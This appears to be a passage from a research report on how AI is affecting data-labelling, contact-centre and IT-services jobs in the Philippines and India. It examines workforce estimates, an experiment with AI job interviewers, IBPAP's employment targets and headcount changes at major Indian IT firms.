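Articles about AI labour often say that two million Filipinos do this work. Tan and Cabato wrote that more than 2 million people did "crowdwork", and attributed the number to "informal government estimates" without naming an agency. Crowdwork covers much more than labelling. A presentation by Oren (2024), of the government's Philippine Institute for Development Studies, defines it to include both online freelancing and small tasks, so a Filipino who designs logos for an Australian shop would count as a crowdworker.

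The nearest official figure is 1.7 million, but it measures something different again. It comes from *Initiatives to Measure the Size of Gig Workers and Online-related Occupations*, by Esquivias, Guillen and colleagues, who added questions about platforms to the national Labor Force Survey in May and June 2021. They found 9.9 million people in short-term or seasonal work, or working for different employers from day to day or week to week. Of these, 1.7 million (17%) used an online platform or mobile app in their work, compared with 20% of all employed Filipinos. The question seems to have picked up ordinary uses of a phone, such as taking orders through an app, as well as work assigned through a platform.

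Other counts vary even more widely. *Profiling Platform Workers in the Philippines* (Jandoc, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 250,000 to 1.5 million online freelancers, and an ASEAN figure of 398,648 "web-based crowd workers" in 2022. The 1.5 million figure appears to come from the payment company PayPal, which surveyed just over 500 Filipino freelancers and people considering freelance work, and put freelancers at around 2% of the population, according to Rappler. Manila Bulletin's *Filipino freelancers bank on gig economy* (2022) gives 1.5 million as the number of people registered on international platforms. The information technology department has used a figure of 4 million online freelancers, according to Inquirer's *Filipino freelancers count on free online tutorials to learn new skills*.

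Of these numbers, only the 10,000 on Remotasks counts people who label data for AI, and it comes from former employees and covers one platform. A 2025 national survey that Jandoc and colleagues analyse included direct questions about paid work through platforms and separated home-based freelancers from drivers and delivery workers, but online freelancing includes programming and design as well as small data tasks. In October 2026 the economist Alexis Antoniades was still urging the government to collect data on the tasks people do as well as their employment status, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (2026).

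### Labelling offices in Indian towns

In India, many labellers are employees who work in offices. Objectways had 2,600 staff in mid-2026 and had hired 300 of them within a month. Its clients are mostly American companies, and its entry-level office jobs pay $210 to $260 a month. NextWealth, headquartered in Bengaluru, employs 5,000 people in 11 offices in smaller towns, and about 60% of them are women, according to BusinessGhana's *Why AI is being trained in rural India*, a republished BBC News story. One NextWealth employee, Indu Nadarajan, labels road markings, headlights and animals for self-driving cars. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the firm's clients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. NextWealth's founder puts pay at about $275 to $550 a month, according to The Gentle Light's summary of an AFP story. These figures come mainly from the companies.

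Labellers near Delhi report lower pay. Employees of Anolytics in Noida told ThePrint that they earned 10,000 to 15,000 rupees a month, very roughly $110 to $160, for a six-day week. They hand their phones to security guards on arrival, and a team leader times their 30-minute lunch. One man was earning 17,000 rupees after four years and thought the company could replace him with a cheaper beginner at any time. A 19-year-old said that taking three days' leave in a row meant dismissal. An executive at Anolytics's sister company, Cogito Tech, denied that the rule existed and said the phone ban was due to clients' confidentiality requirements.

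Some firms keep only a small core of staff in their offices, so an office doesn't guarantee steady employment. Macgence, a data-labelling firm, has just over 20 annotators at its Noida office and thousands who work remotely. ThePrint found that many companies had moved to remote work to save on rent.

For many people these jobs are still an improvement. The head of another rural firm told the BBC that about 70% of the staff there are women, many in their first salaried job. At Objectways, Mohamed Afsar was the first in the family to attend college and now oversees 600 employees. The data company Karya, which recruits low-income Indians, says 72% of its workers had no income before. In Mindanao, too, people stayed because they had few alternatives. One worker, Paul, told Tan and Cabato in July 2023 that he had decided to leave Remotasks, but a month later he was still there because he didn't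 know where else to go.

A local job can also keep someone from taking a better option. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) describes a young woman from Chittoor who planned to move to Chennai for a master's degree. Then a data company opened an office in her town, and the new jobs became an argument for staying. The most harmful work is content moderation, which often goes to the same firms. GIZ links repeated exposure to violent and abusive material with anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and says confidentiality agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm.

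India's totals are little more reliable than the Philippines'. The American company Scry AI estimates that at least 200,000 people label data in India's villages and small towns, roughly half of the world's labelling workforce, according to New Vision. That would put the world total near 400,000, a fifth of the number often given for the Philippines alone, so the two figures cannot both describe the same kind of work. ThePrint cites a research firm that valued India's labelling market at $419 million in 2025. But 200,000 full-time workers on Objectways' lowest office wage would cost about $504 million a year in pay alone, so either many of them work part-time or the market figure leaves out a lot of business.

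### Specialist work and automatic labelling

As chatbots improved, developers wanted people who could find mistakes in a proof or a diagnosis. Some Indian firms have moved toward this kind of work. iMerit's *AI data jobs attract highly skilled Indians* profiles Sushovan Das, a dentist who left clinical practice and began marking up medical records for AI systems. Karya says that experienced workers can move from collecting language data to evaluating AI.

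The advertised pay for experts is far above what Remotasks workers reported. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 openings with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Only 18% were open to applicants worldwide. A freelancer's monthly income also depends on how many hours of work they get. Mercor, a large supplier of expert labellers, had more than 30,000 contractors in April 2026 and paid them over $2 million a day, according to AI for Social Impact. That averages about $67 each a day, or 80 minutes' work at $50 an hour. The average contractor therefore gets little work, unless most earn much less per hour than the median advertised rate.

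Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) found the same shortage of tasks on another platform, Mindrift. Between March and July 2025, its reporters collected more than 5,770 Mindrift adverts for AI "tutors" and similar roles, which had only 238 different job titles. Recruits described waiting weeks or months for a task. Mindrift said the number of tasks fluctuates and it needs a large pool because contributors usually work only a few hours a week. Researchers who spoke to the reporters thought the platforms also collect recruits to impress clients and investors.

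The sociologist Antonio Casilli disputes that demand has shifted to specialists. He says that in over ten years of research his team has often met people with advanced degrees doing basic image work, so adverts for graduates may describe the same workforce in grander terms. Mindrift's sister platform was advertising for ordinary annotators in several Indian cities in June 2025. *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (Perrigo, 2025) argued that it was premature to declare, as an essay had that summer, that low-paid data work was ending. In October, AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan in Colombia who worked for five platforms and earned 5 to 25 US cents a task. In 2026, Objectways was hiring hundreds of people to watch robot videos. Expert work has grown, but the evidence so far suggests that it has added to simple labelling rather than replaced it.

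Automation is a more direct threat to the simple tasks. A model can draw the boxes first for a person to correct, or flag only the doubtful images for checking. Language models can sort short texts and compare chatbot answers, and a developer can check code or arithmetic by running it. Companies also train models on synthetic data, which software generates. GIZ argues that people still have to validate this data because it can repeat old biases and miss context, but validation may take far fewer hours than labelling from scratch.

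Afsar said that 200 people at Objectways can process 70 hours of video a day, while clients send 1,000 hours. Processing all of it by the current method would take about 2,860 people, more than the company employs. If software drew the first set of labels and people could check them in a quarter of the time (a hypothetical figure), about 710 people would be enough. Afsar's 600 people could process 840 hours instead of 210 but would still be behind, so at first automation might cut the backlog without cutting jobs. Once the backlog was gone, further gains would reduce the number of people needed unless clients sent more video.

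### Labelling as a replacement for call-centre jobs

Labelling jobs seem too few to make up for heavy job losses in call centres. If AI removed one in ten of the Philippines' 1.68 million contact-centre and business-process jobs, 168,000 people would need other work, about 17 times the reported Filipino workforce of Remotasks at its height. Other platforms and firms also employ labellers, but no count suggests that they employ nearly enough to make up the difference. In India, Scry AI's 200,000 rural labellers equal about 3% of the technology industry's direct workforce. Nasscom has estimated that labelling could employ up to 1 million Indians by 2030, but ThePrint notes that this is a potential figure and includes part-time work.

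Pay would fall for most people who switched to data labelling. The average Philippine IT-BPM employee earned the equivalent of about $750 a month in 2021, though that average includes managers and programmers. Someone who earned the minimum wage on Remotasks for 26 days a month would have made $156 to $260, and workers said they often earned less. The gap is harder to measure in India because labelling firms often choose towns where living costs are low. A comfortable salary in Karur would buy much less in Bengaluru, and a call-centre worker there may have a home loan and children in school.

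Freelance labellers also lack the protections of a regular job. Jandoc and colleagues cite a global estimate that about 41% of online platform workers have health insurance and about 20% have a pension. Most platform workers in the Philippines count as independent contractors, with no right to the minimum wage, paid leave or an employer's social insurance contributions. Employees of Indian labelling firms formally have more protection, but one annotator in Gurugram told ThePrint that she received no social security benefits.

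Call-centre work and data labelling share only some skills. Call-centre workers are paid largely for speaking English well and handling upset customers. FiftyTwo's *Human Touch* points out that labelling images often needs no spoken English. This helps firms recruit in small towns, but it also means that call-centre workers have little advantage over school leavers. Rating chatbot answers suits call-centre workers better, especially quality analysts, who already score conversations. Jandoc and colleagues report that Filipinos move between BPO jobs and online freelancing, and that many of the tasks are similar. So some call-centre workers can move into labelling, particularly those who write well or know a specialist field.

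It is also unclear how long the work will last. Aiswarya Palaniswamy, who labels robot and car footage at Objectways, expects the job to be safe because "there will always be data." Prasanto Roy, a former Nasscom vice president, told ThePrint that the number of such jobs will fall as AI absorbs more human knowledge. S. Krishnan, who leads India's information technology ministry, wants Indians to do AI work that depends on particular human knowledge, such as translating between the country's languages. He told The New York Times that India should avoid adding too many AI jobs that could disappear as back-office jobs did.

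## Philippine contact centres: employment since 2022

The Philippine outsourcing industry has added workers every year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, though growth has slowed. Ayeng (2026) reports in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* that contact centres employed 1.62 million people in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025. Their revenue rose from $31.7 billion to $33.9 billion. The whole IT-BPM sector added about 70,000 jobs that year, about 60,000 of them in contact centres and back-office services combined.

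### Jobs and revenue

The table gives the sector's totals as IBPAP has reported them, followed by the association's forecasts from July 2026.

| Year | Revenue (US$ billion) | Growth | Jobs (million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 29.5 | – | 1.44 | – |
| 2022 | 32.5 | 10% | 1.57 | 9% |
| 2023 | 35.5 | 9% | 1.70 | 8% |
| 2024 | 38.0 | 7% | 1.82 | 7% |
| 2025 | 40.3 | 6% | 1.89 | 4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 42.3 | 5% | 1.96 | 4% |
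| 2027 (forecast) | 45.3 | 7% | 1.99 | 2% |

Most articles round 2025 revenue to $40 billion and employment to 1.9 million jobs, which changes the growth rates. Job growth for 2025 appears as 3.7%, 4% or 4.4%, depending on the rounding. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) says the gap between revenue growth and job growth widened in 2025, but its own figures put the gap at 0.6 percentage points that year and 1.0 in 2023. With the more exact totals, the 2025 gap is about 2 points. Revenue seems to be growing faster than employment, but one year of rounded data is weak evidence of a trend.

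Revenue per worker rose only 4%, from about $20,500 in 2021 to $21,300 in 2025, far less than American inflation. If AI had let each worker handle much more work at the old prices, the figure would have risen faster. But suppliers may have passed their savings on to clients, and the peso's fall against the dollar also let them charge fewer dollars for the same labour.

The 60,000 extra contact-centre jobs are a net change in headcount (hires minus departures), though Ayeng's article treats the figure as the number of people hired. Jack Madrid, then IBPAP's president, put yearly staff turnover at contact centres at around 40% in 2024, according to the newspaper Malaya. At that rate, about 650,000 of the 1.62 million workers would have left their jobs during 2025, and employers would have hired about 710,000 people, many of them from other call centres. A company with that turnover can also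 shrink by a tenth in three months just by not replacing people who leave.

### The lower target for 2028

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, IBPAP aimed to add 1.1 million jobs in six years, bringing the sector to 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028 (The Philippine Star, *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028*, 2022). On July 14, 2026, it replaced those targets with a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million jobs and $43.3 to $50.5 billion (IBPAP, 2026). The top of the new jobs range is 360,000 below the old target, and the bottom is slightly below the sector's current employment.

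The yearly growth needed to reach a target in the three years from 2025 to 2028 is

growth = (target ÷ current jobs)^(1/3) − 1

The old target required growth of about 9.6% a year, or (2.5 ÷ 1.9)^(1/3) − 1. The new best case requires about 4%, or (2.14 ÷ 1.9)^(1/3) − 1. The sector grew 3.7% in 2025. The economist JC Punongbayan, who made this comparison in The Straits Times, concludes that the cut to the target was partly a correction of ambitious expectations and does not by itself show that AI caused an employment shock.

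The sector's early progress complicates that explanation. Growing from 1.44 million jobs in 2021 to 2.5 million in 2028 required an increase of about 8.2% a year. At that rate the sector would have had 1.82 million jobs in 2024, which is the number IBPAP reported. Hiring was on schedule for three years, then fell about 80,000 jobs short in 2025. But revenue was already behind in 2024, when it grew by about 7% instead of the planned 10.4%.

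In June 2026 the contact-centre association, which had just renamed itself the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines (CXAP), still hoped for 2.3 million jobs in its segment by 2028. Reaching that target would have required growth of 11% a year from 2025, but CXAP was forecasting 2.8% for 2026. IBPAP abandoned the sector-wide target five weeks later.

IBPAP had also lowered its targets before generative AI was a business tool. Its previous plan assumed that employment would grow by 8% a year, and BusinessWorld's *Outsourcing industry tempers goals* reported a cut to between 3% and 7% for 2020 to 2022. This put the 2022 target at 1.42 to 1.57 million jobs. Actual employment that year was 1.57 million, the top of the range, and revenue slightly exceeded its own range. IBPAP's targets have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low, so a cut in them is a poor guide to what will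 happen.

AI was one of several reasons IBPAP gave for the 2026 revision. *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) reports that Madrid also cited geopolitical uncertainty, clients taking longer to decide on offshore projects, and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt, Vietnam and Colombia. IBPAP had been reworking the plan because of AI since at least February 2024 (The Philippine Star, 2024), and it had scheduled a midpoint review for 2025 in any case.

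The 2022 plan implied revenue of $23,600 per worker in 2028, and the new best case implies the same. If IBPAP had cut its jobs target mainly because it expected AI to let fewer people do the same work, revenue per worker should have gone up. Instead, the association expects less business and proportionally fewer workers. AI could still be responsible for some of the lost business, for example if clients insist on lower prices or automate simple requests before they reach Manila.

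The worst case looks more like automation, because revenue rises by 7% from 2025 while employment falls by 2%. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) highlighted this split. But the factors Cruz reports for this scenario are investment policy, the supply of skilled workers, infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business in the Philippines. Revenue per worker would be about $23,400, almost the same as in the best case.

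IBPAP's yearly forecasts also make the best case look unlikely. The association expects only 30,000 new jobs in 2027, bringing the sector to 1.99 million. The sector would then have to add 150,000 jobs in 2028, a rise of 7.5%, to reach 2.14 million. The forecast for 2026 has hardly changed. In January, Manila Bulletin (2026) reported an expected 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion in revenue, and by July the forecast was 1.96 million jobs and $42.3 billion.

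### Slok's argument from unemployment

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in August that if AI were displacing white-collar workers on a large scale, the effect should appear first in the Philippines and India (Slok, 2026). Instead, unemployment had fallen to about 5% in the Philippines and 6% in India. In 2021 the rates were 9% and about 7%, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

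Slok adds that call-centre employment in the Philippines has risen every year since 2016 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. (That number matches the whole IT-BPM sector, not call centres alone.) Slok explains the growth with the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. Slok argues that AI similarly makes customer service cheaper, so companies buy more of it. On this account, demand is price-elastic enough for the added work to outweigh the labour that AI saves.

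Even large job losses in the IT-BPM sector would be hard to detect in the national unemployment rate. The sector accounts for about 3.7% of Philippine jobs, according to a World Bank figure reported by Manila Bulletin (2025). If a tenth of its workers, 189,000 people, lost their jobs and none found another, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points in a labour force of about 52 million. The official monthly rate moves by more than that for unrelated reasons. In 2025 it went from 3.7% in June to 5.3% in July and back to 3.9% in August. In India, where the technology industry employs about 1% of all workers, the same proportional loss would add only 0.1 points.

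Unemployment was 9% in 2021 because the Philippines was still under pandemic restrictions, and most of the fall since then reflects the reopening of the economy. The rate was around 5% before the pandemic and about the same in July 2026. Many Filipinos also cannot afford to be unemployed for long, so a laid-off call-centre worker may start selling food or take occasional freelance tasks. That worker counts as employed, even at a fraction of the old income.

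Job losses also would not necessarily appear in the Philippines first. Rogelberg puts average pay for American call-centre workers at $2,866 a month, while Filipino workers earn between about $243 and $1,948. A company that can automate the same task in either country saves more by starting with its American staff. It might even move some of its remaining work to Manila, raising Philippine employment while its total number of customer-service workers fell.

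The sector's headcount is a better test than national unemployment, and by that measure Slok is right that there was no mass displacement through 2025. A 10% loss of jobs would have been visible in the headcount data. But the same data fit poorly with the Jevons explanation. Much of the growth since 2016 came before companies used generative AI, and the growth rate has since fallen by about half. If cheaper service were driving demand, hiring should have sped up. A proper test would also need the number of customer contacts and the price of each, which headcount and revenue totals do not provide.

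The totals also do not show how many jobs there would have been without AI. Punongbayan makes the general point that hiring might have been stronger without automation. The sector added 70,000 jobs in 2025, and would have added about 130,000 if it had kept growing at its 2024 rate. The difference of 60,000 is not an estimate of AI's effect, because competition from other countries, hesitant clients and proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres may all have reduced hiring.

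Growth in total employment can also hide individual job losses. Inquirer's *How AI is changing call centers in the Philippines* (2024) describes a Manila outsourcing worker who wrote one original article a week until the employer adopted ChatGPT, and then had to produce 20. The articles contained errors that the writers struggled to fix, and backlogs built up. Eight of the ten people on the team, including this worker, later lost their jobs. The worker then found work at an Accenture call centre, checking AI-generated data for Meta, so this worker's move left the industry's job total unchanged.

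### How companies use AI

The most cited figure on AI and Philippine outsourcing jobs comes from a small IBPAP survey of 60 companies, conducted in 2024 and released that November. Lim (2025), in *Call center employees in the Philippines aren’t worried about AI*, reports that about 8% had cut staff and 56% were actively integrating AI into their work. The Star's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat* (2024) adds that 10% had fully implemented AI, and that the most affected jobs were in customer support, data entry and quality assurance.

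The 8 per cent of companies that reported cutting jobs amounts to about five of the 60 surveyed. IBPAP represents some 400 companies, so a few different respondents could have changed the result noticeably. The percentage also counts companies rather than workers, so it gives a firm that removed ten jobs the same weight as one that removed a thousand, and it leaves out any hiring at other firms. The cause is a little uncertain too, because the Inquirer attributes the cuts directly to AI, whereas Lim writes that automation was the likely reason.

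CXAP ran a newer survey in 2026, asking contact-centre executives about the previous year. Just over half of the firms were at a "moderate" stage of AI adoption, according to The Manila Times' *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* (2026). Executives ranked AI and automation third among the reasons for growth, after expanding existing accounts and winning new clients. The ranking does not show that AI led existing clients to send more work. The biggest obstacle to wider AI use was a shortage of staff with the right skills, ahead of cost and data quality.

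Much of the companies' AI use may still consist of trials. IBPAP's head of AI said in 2024 that two-thirds of its members were using the technology, and People Matters later reported that more than two-thirds were running pilot projects.

Some automation has been going on for years without shrinking the industry. Laurent Junique, who runs the outsourcing company TDCX, told Lim that password resets made up 10 to 15% of the calls TDCX handled for one airline until software took them over. Junique expects companies to keep moving toward more complex work, which they can charge more for, but concedes there will be job losses.

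Most of the AI tools that workers describe assist them with their work. Renz Miguel Marquez, a trainer at a Makati call centre that serves an American broadband company, told Lim that one such tool listens to calls and gathers relevant information. Faster answers leave staff more time to sell to the caller. In Davao, Paul Catacutan Aquino uses AI to draft replies and summarise information for email and chat customers (Guanzon, 2026, *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*). He welcomes the help but worries about what will happen if companies hand more of the work to AI.

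Employers have taken part of the gain as higher output. Bahala, the worker who described an AI program as a boss, also told Rest of World that 30 calls filled an eight-hour shift at a previous job without AI. Bahala now takes 30 calls before lunch, with a limit of five to seven minutes each, for the same base pay. The change of employer may explain part of the increase. In another reported case, the time allowed for a task fell from 200 seconds to 170. A worker who meets the new limit completes about 18% more tasks an hour, close to the average 15% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured.

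Employers can also cut work without ending anyone's employment. Philippine law lets a company place staff on "floating status" for up to six months, without work or pay, while they formally keep their jobs. John Kyle Enero of the BPO Industry Employees Network told Guanzon that the group had documented cases in which plans to introduce AI led to such suspensions. Employee counts based on company records could include these people.

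The best-known suspensions have stated causes other than AI. Ammachchi reports that the Indian firm Wipro put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status for alleged poor performance. The American company TTEC allegedly did the same to at least 1,500 workers at several sites, and former employees blamed the loss of a contract with the phone company Verizon. A client might end a contract because it has automated the work or found a cheaper supplier.

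### AI interviewers for call-centre jobs

Recruitment is a large outsourced business in the Philippines because call centres replace so many staff each year. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested the effects of having an AI agent conduct job interviews. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by Teleperformance, a large outsourcing company. PSG was hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients, at monthly wages of 16,000 to 25,000 pesos (about $280 to $435).

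The company received 70,884 applications between March 7 and June 7, 2025, and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. An AI agent called Anna interviewed applicants in the first group (40,103 applications) by phone. Human recruiters interviewed the second group (13,557), and applicants in the third (13,396) could choose between Anna and a human recruiter. Anna combined a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and it told applicants at the start that they were talking to an AI.

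The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, including work experience and willingness to work changing shifts. Applicants who completed the interview then took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment isolates the effect of automating the interview.

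PSG's recruiters had mostly expected the AI agent to do no better than they did. It did better on all three main outcomes:

| Share of all applicants who... | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The gain in retention in the last row arose because more applicants received offers, and more of those who accepted turned up and got through the first checks and training. Once they had started, people hired through AI interviews were about as likely to quit or be dismissed in the first month as those hired through human interviews. After a month, 2,172 of the 2,653 people who started after an AI interview remained, as did 626 of the 763 who started after a human interview, or 82% of each group. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian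 and Henkel, 2026), a later version of the paper, also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The AI agent seems to have helped mainly because its interviews were more thorough. Half of them covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of those by human recruiters, who more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement. Human-led interviews that covered more topics also tended to lead to offers. But recruiters knew which interviews the AI had done, and judging those applicants more generously could explain some of the difference. They scored AI interviews slightly higher on average, 2.01 out of 3 against 1.90, but relied less on that score and more on the language test.

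Given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI agent rather than a person. Convenience probably helped, since the agent could call at any time, including immediately after the invitation. Those who chose it had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person. In a follow-up survey, which only 14% of those invited completed, applicants found the AI conversation less natural but rated the overall experience about the same. In the AI group, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% in the human group. The technology failed in 7% of the AI interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with a machine.

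The experiment's random assignment and size make its main results convincing for this company. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, cautions that the results come from one recruitment provider and mostly entry-level service jobs, and do not justify letting AI select people by itself. A possible conflict of interest is that PSG supplied the data and Jabarian became its unpaid chief AI economist after the study, though PSG had no part in the analysis.

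PSG's clients had a steady supply of vacancies, and better interviews filled more of them. Even if every recruiter used the same AI system, the number of jobs in the industry would still depend on how many people call centres wanted, so more offers at one recruiter do not mean more jobs overall. The system more clearly reduced recruiters' work. Full interviews with everyone in the AI group, at 10 to 20 minutes each, would have taken human staff roughly 6,700 to 13,400 hours. The actual saving was smaller, because many interviews ended early or never took place and people still had to review the results.

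### Openings for beginners

When a contact centre automates password resets and simple billing questions, it removes the tasks on which new workers usually start. Total employment can keep growing while fewer people get a first job, and the Philippine data are not detailed enough to show whether this is happening. According to the Manila Times column, nobody has published employment figures for the country's outsourcing industry by age. The published totals also do not separate fresh graduates from people who move between call centres.

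High turnover makes the number of first jobs sensitive to growth. Suppose 40% of contact-centre workers leave their employers each year, and three-quarters of them (an invented figure) move to another contact centre. The other quarter leave the industry, which opens up jobs equal to 10% of the workforce. If the industry also grows by 7%, newcomers can fill positions equal to 17% of the workforce. If it grows by 3.7%, that falls to 13.7%, about a fifth fewer, even though total employment is still rising. The Philippines produces around 850,000 graduates a year, so a drop of this size in one of the country's largest sources of first jobs would matter.

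This calculation holds whether or not AI is the cause of slower growth. AI would add to the effect if it also led employers to prefer experienced staff. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, most applicants for jobs that the company classed as entry-level already had some customer service experience, which recruiters considered when scoring interviews. Fewer than one in ten applications led to an offer. However, the experiment covered only three months, so it does not show whether beginners' chances had become worse.

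The direct evidence that automation is reducing employment consists of a few accounts from inside companies. David Sudolsky, chief executive of the outsourcing company Boldr, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in a report republished by The Star in 2024, that automating the simplest work, mainly in online retail, had made it harder to hire new people or replace some who left. He no longer expects the industry to add hundreds of thousands of jobs for new graduates. "Jose", who spent more than a decade at a large outsourcing firm, told The Manila Times that the firm had automated its routine performance reports from about 2022, stopped hiring from outside and moved existing employees between departments. By 2025 half of Jose's department had gone. The company recorded the cuts as redundancies and never formally blamed automation, so labour officials reading its filings would not have known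 the reason.

American payroll data show a similar pattern, with weak hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That makes the Philippine accounts more plausible, but the two labour markets differ. A task that an American company stops giving to its own junior staff may go to Manila.

Outsourcing companies are still hiring in the Philippines. Ammachchi lists more than a dozen foreign companies that expanded there in the year to July 2026, among them Concentrix, whose new site in Quezon City should create 4,000 jobs. CXAP also points to new roles such as AI trainer and prompt engineer, but does not say how many people hold them. Some of the growth is in jobs that a new graduate could not easily get. Omega Healthcare, for example, plans to double its Philippine staff to 5,000 and has been recruiting nurses with American licences.

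## Indian IT services: job cuts, new contracts and renewed hiring

India's largest software suppliers have had a harder few years than the Philippine contact centres. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the biggest of them and India's largest private employer, shrank by about 23,000 employees in FY26. It has since begun to grow again, as have most of its main rivals. Clients have been demanding lower prices because of AI, as well as contracts that pay for results.

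### Selling engineers' hours

For decades these companies mainly sold time. A client paid an hourly or daily rate for each programmer, so

revenue = people on projects × hours billed per person × hourly rate

and a supplier that wanted to grow had to hire. It staffed projects as a pyramid, with a few architects and managers at the top and a broad base of new engineering graduates, known in India as freshers, who start on roughly 350,000 rupees ($3,800) a year. Companies recruited freshers by the tens of thousands and kept some of them on the "bench", paid but without a project, so that a large contract could start quickly. Size won business, because a client with a big job wanted a supplier with people to spare.

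Hourly billing gives a supplier little reason to save labour. If a tool cuts the hours a project needs by 30%, the bill falls by 30%, while the supplier still pays for its offices and managers. Revenue and headcount therefore grew together for most of the industry's history, and investors treated hiring plans as a sign of how much work a company expected.

### Three numbers for the cuts at TCS

In July 2025 TCS announced that it planned to lay off about 12,000 employees during the financial year, roughly 2% of its workforce, mostly in middle and senior grades. The chief executive, K Krithivasan, blamed mismatched skills and the difficulty of placing some people on projects, and denied that AI's productivity gains were the reason.

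The second number, 19,755, is the fall in TCS's headcount between July and September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) called it the company's steepest-ever cut and said it includes both people TCS fired and people who left voluntarily. The figure is also net of new hires. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) wrongly describes the same episode as a decision to "lay off nearly 20,000 people".

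Resignations alone could have produced a fall of that size. At Infosys, the second-largest supplier, 14.3% of IT services staff left voluntarily in the year to September 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). At that rate, a company with TCS's 613,000 employees would lose about 22,000 people to resignation each quarter. TCS said in October 2025 that it had let go about 1% of its workforce so far, or roughly 6,000 people, far fewer than 19,755.

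The third number is TCS's net loss of 23,460 employees, or 3.9%, over the whole of FY26. Its workforce fell from 607,979 in March 2025 to 584,519 a year later, according to The Star's *The end of ‘easy’ IT jobs*. The company's quarterly reports show a gain of 5,090 in the first quarter, losses of 19,755 in the second and 11,151 in the third, and a gain of 2,356 in the fourth. The annual fall already includes the quarterly losses, so adding them together would count the same losses twice. Neither the annual nor the quarterly figures show how many of the 12,000 planned dismissals took place.

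### Headcount at the five largest firms

TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra together employ about 1.5 million people. Over FY26 their combined headcount fell by about 7,000. Since TCS shrank by more than 23,000, the other four must have added about 16,000 between them.

In the first half of FY27, from April to September 2026, the five companies added 16,055 people, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard. The earlier figure looks suspicious, because it covers the quarter in which TCS shrank by almost 20,000, and a reader might expect a minus sign. The companies' own reports confirm that it was a gain:

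| Company | March 2025 | September 2025 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 607,979 | 593,314 | −14,665 |
| Infosys | 323,578 | 331,991 | +8,413 |
| HCLTech | 223,420 | 226,640 | +3,220 |
| Wipro | 233,346 | 235,492 | +2,146 |
| Tech Mahindra | 148,731 | 152,714 | +3,983 |
| Total | 1,537,054 | 1,540,151 | +3,097 |

The second half of FY26 was therefore worse than the first, with a combined loss of about 10,000 employees. The five companies had added 16,055 by September 2026, which left them with only about 6,000 more people than a year earlier, an increase of 0.4%. A twelve-month comparison is more reliable than a half-year one because many graduates join in the summer. Infosys, for instance, added 4,480 people between July and September 2026 but just 551 over the year.

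As in the Philippines, much of the hiring replaces people who leave, so it doesn't show up as growth in headcount. If its latest voluntary attrition rate of 12.7% applied to the whole company, Infosys had to replace around 42,000 people that year.

Wipro was the exception to the recovery, with a large drop in headcount in the latest quarter. TCS added 4,258 people, its third quarterly increase in a row, and Tech Mahindra grew for the first time in a year. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsights told Business Standard that this was not a revival. He put the half-year gain at only 11,000 to 12,000 and expected the five companies to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the full year, which he called the lowest in a decade. That would be weak by past standards but better than FY26, when headcount fell.

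Freshers make up much of the new intake. Infosys hired 8,000 in the half-year and plans to hire 20,000 over the full year, while TCS expects to hire 25,000. In the boom year of FY22, TCS hired about 100,000 freshers and Infosys 85,000, so the two companies now offer them roughly a quarter as many openings. Some experienced workers are faring worse. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people than they replaced, particularly those with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and routine technical support.

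### Wider counts of jobs and layoffs

Nasscom, the trade association, estimated that the whole Indian technology industry added 135,000 net jobs in FY26, an increase of 2.3%. This is compatible with the loss of jobs at the five largest suppliers, which employ only about a quarter of the industry's workers. If both figures are right, the rest of the industry added about 142,000 jobs. However, Nasscom made its estimate before the financial year ended, and it also promotes the industry.

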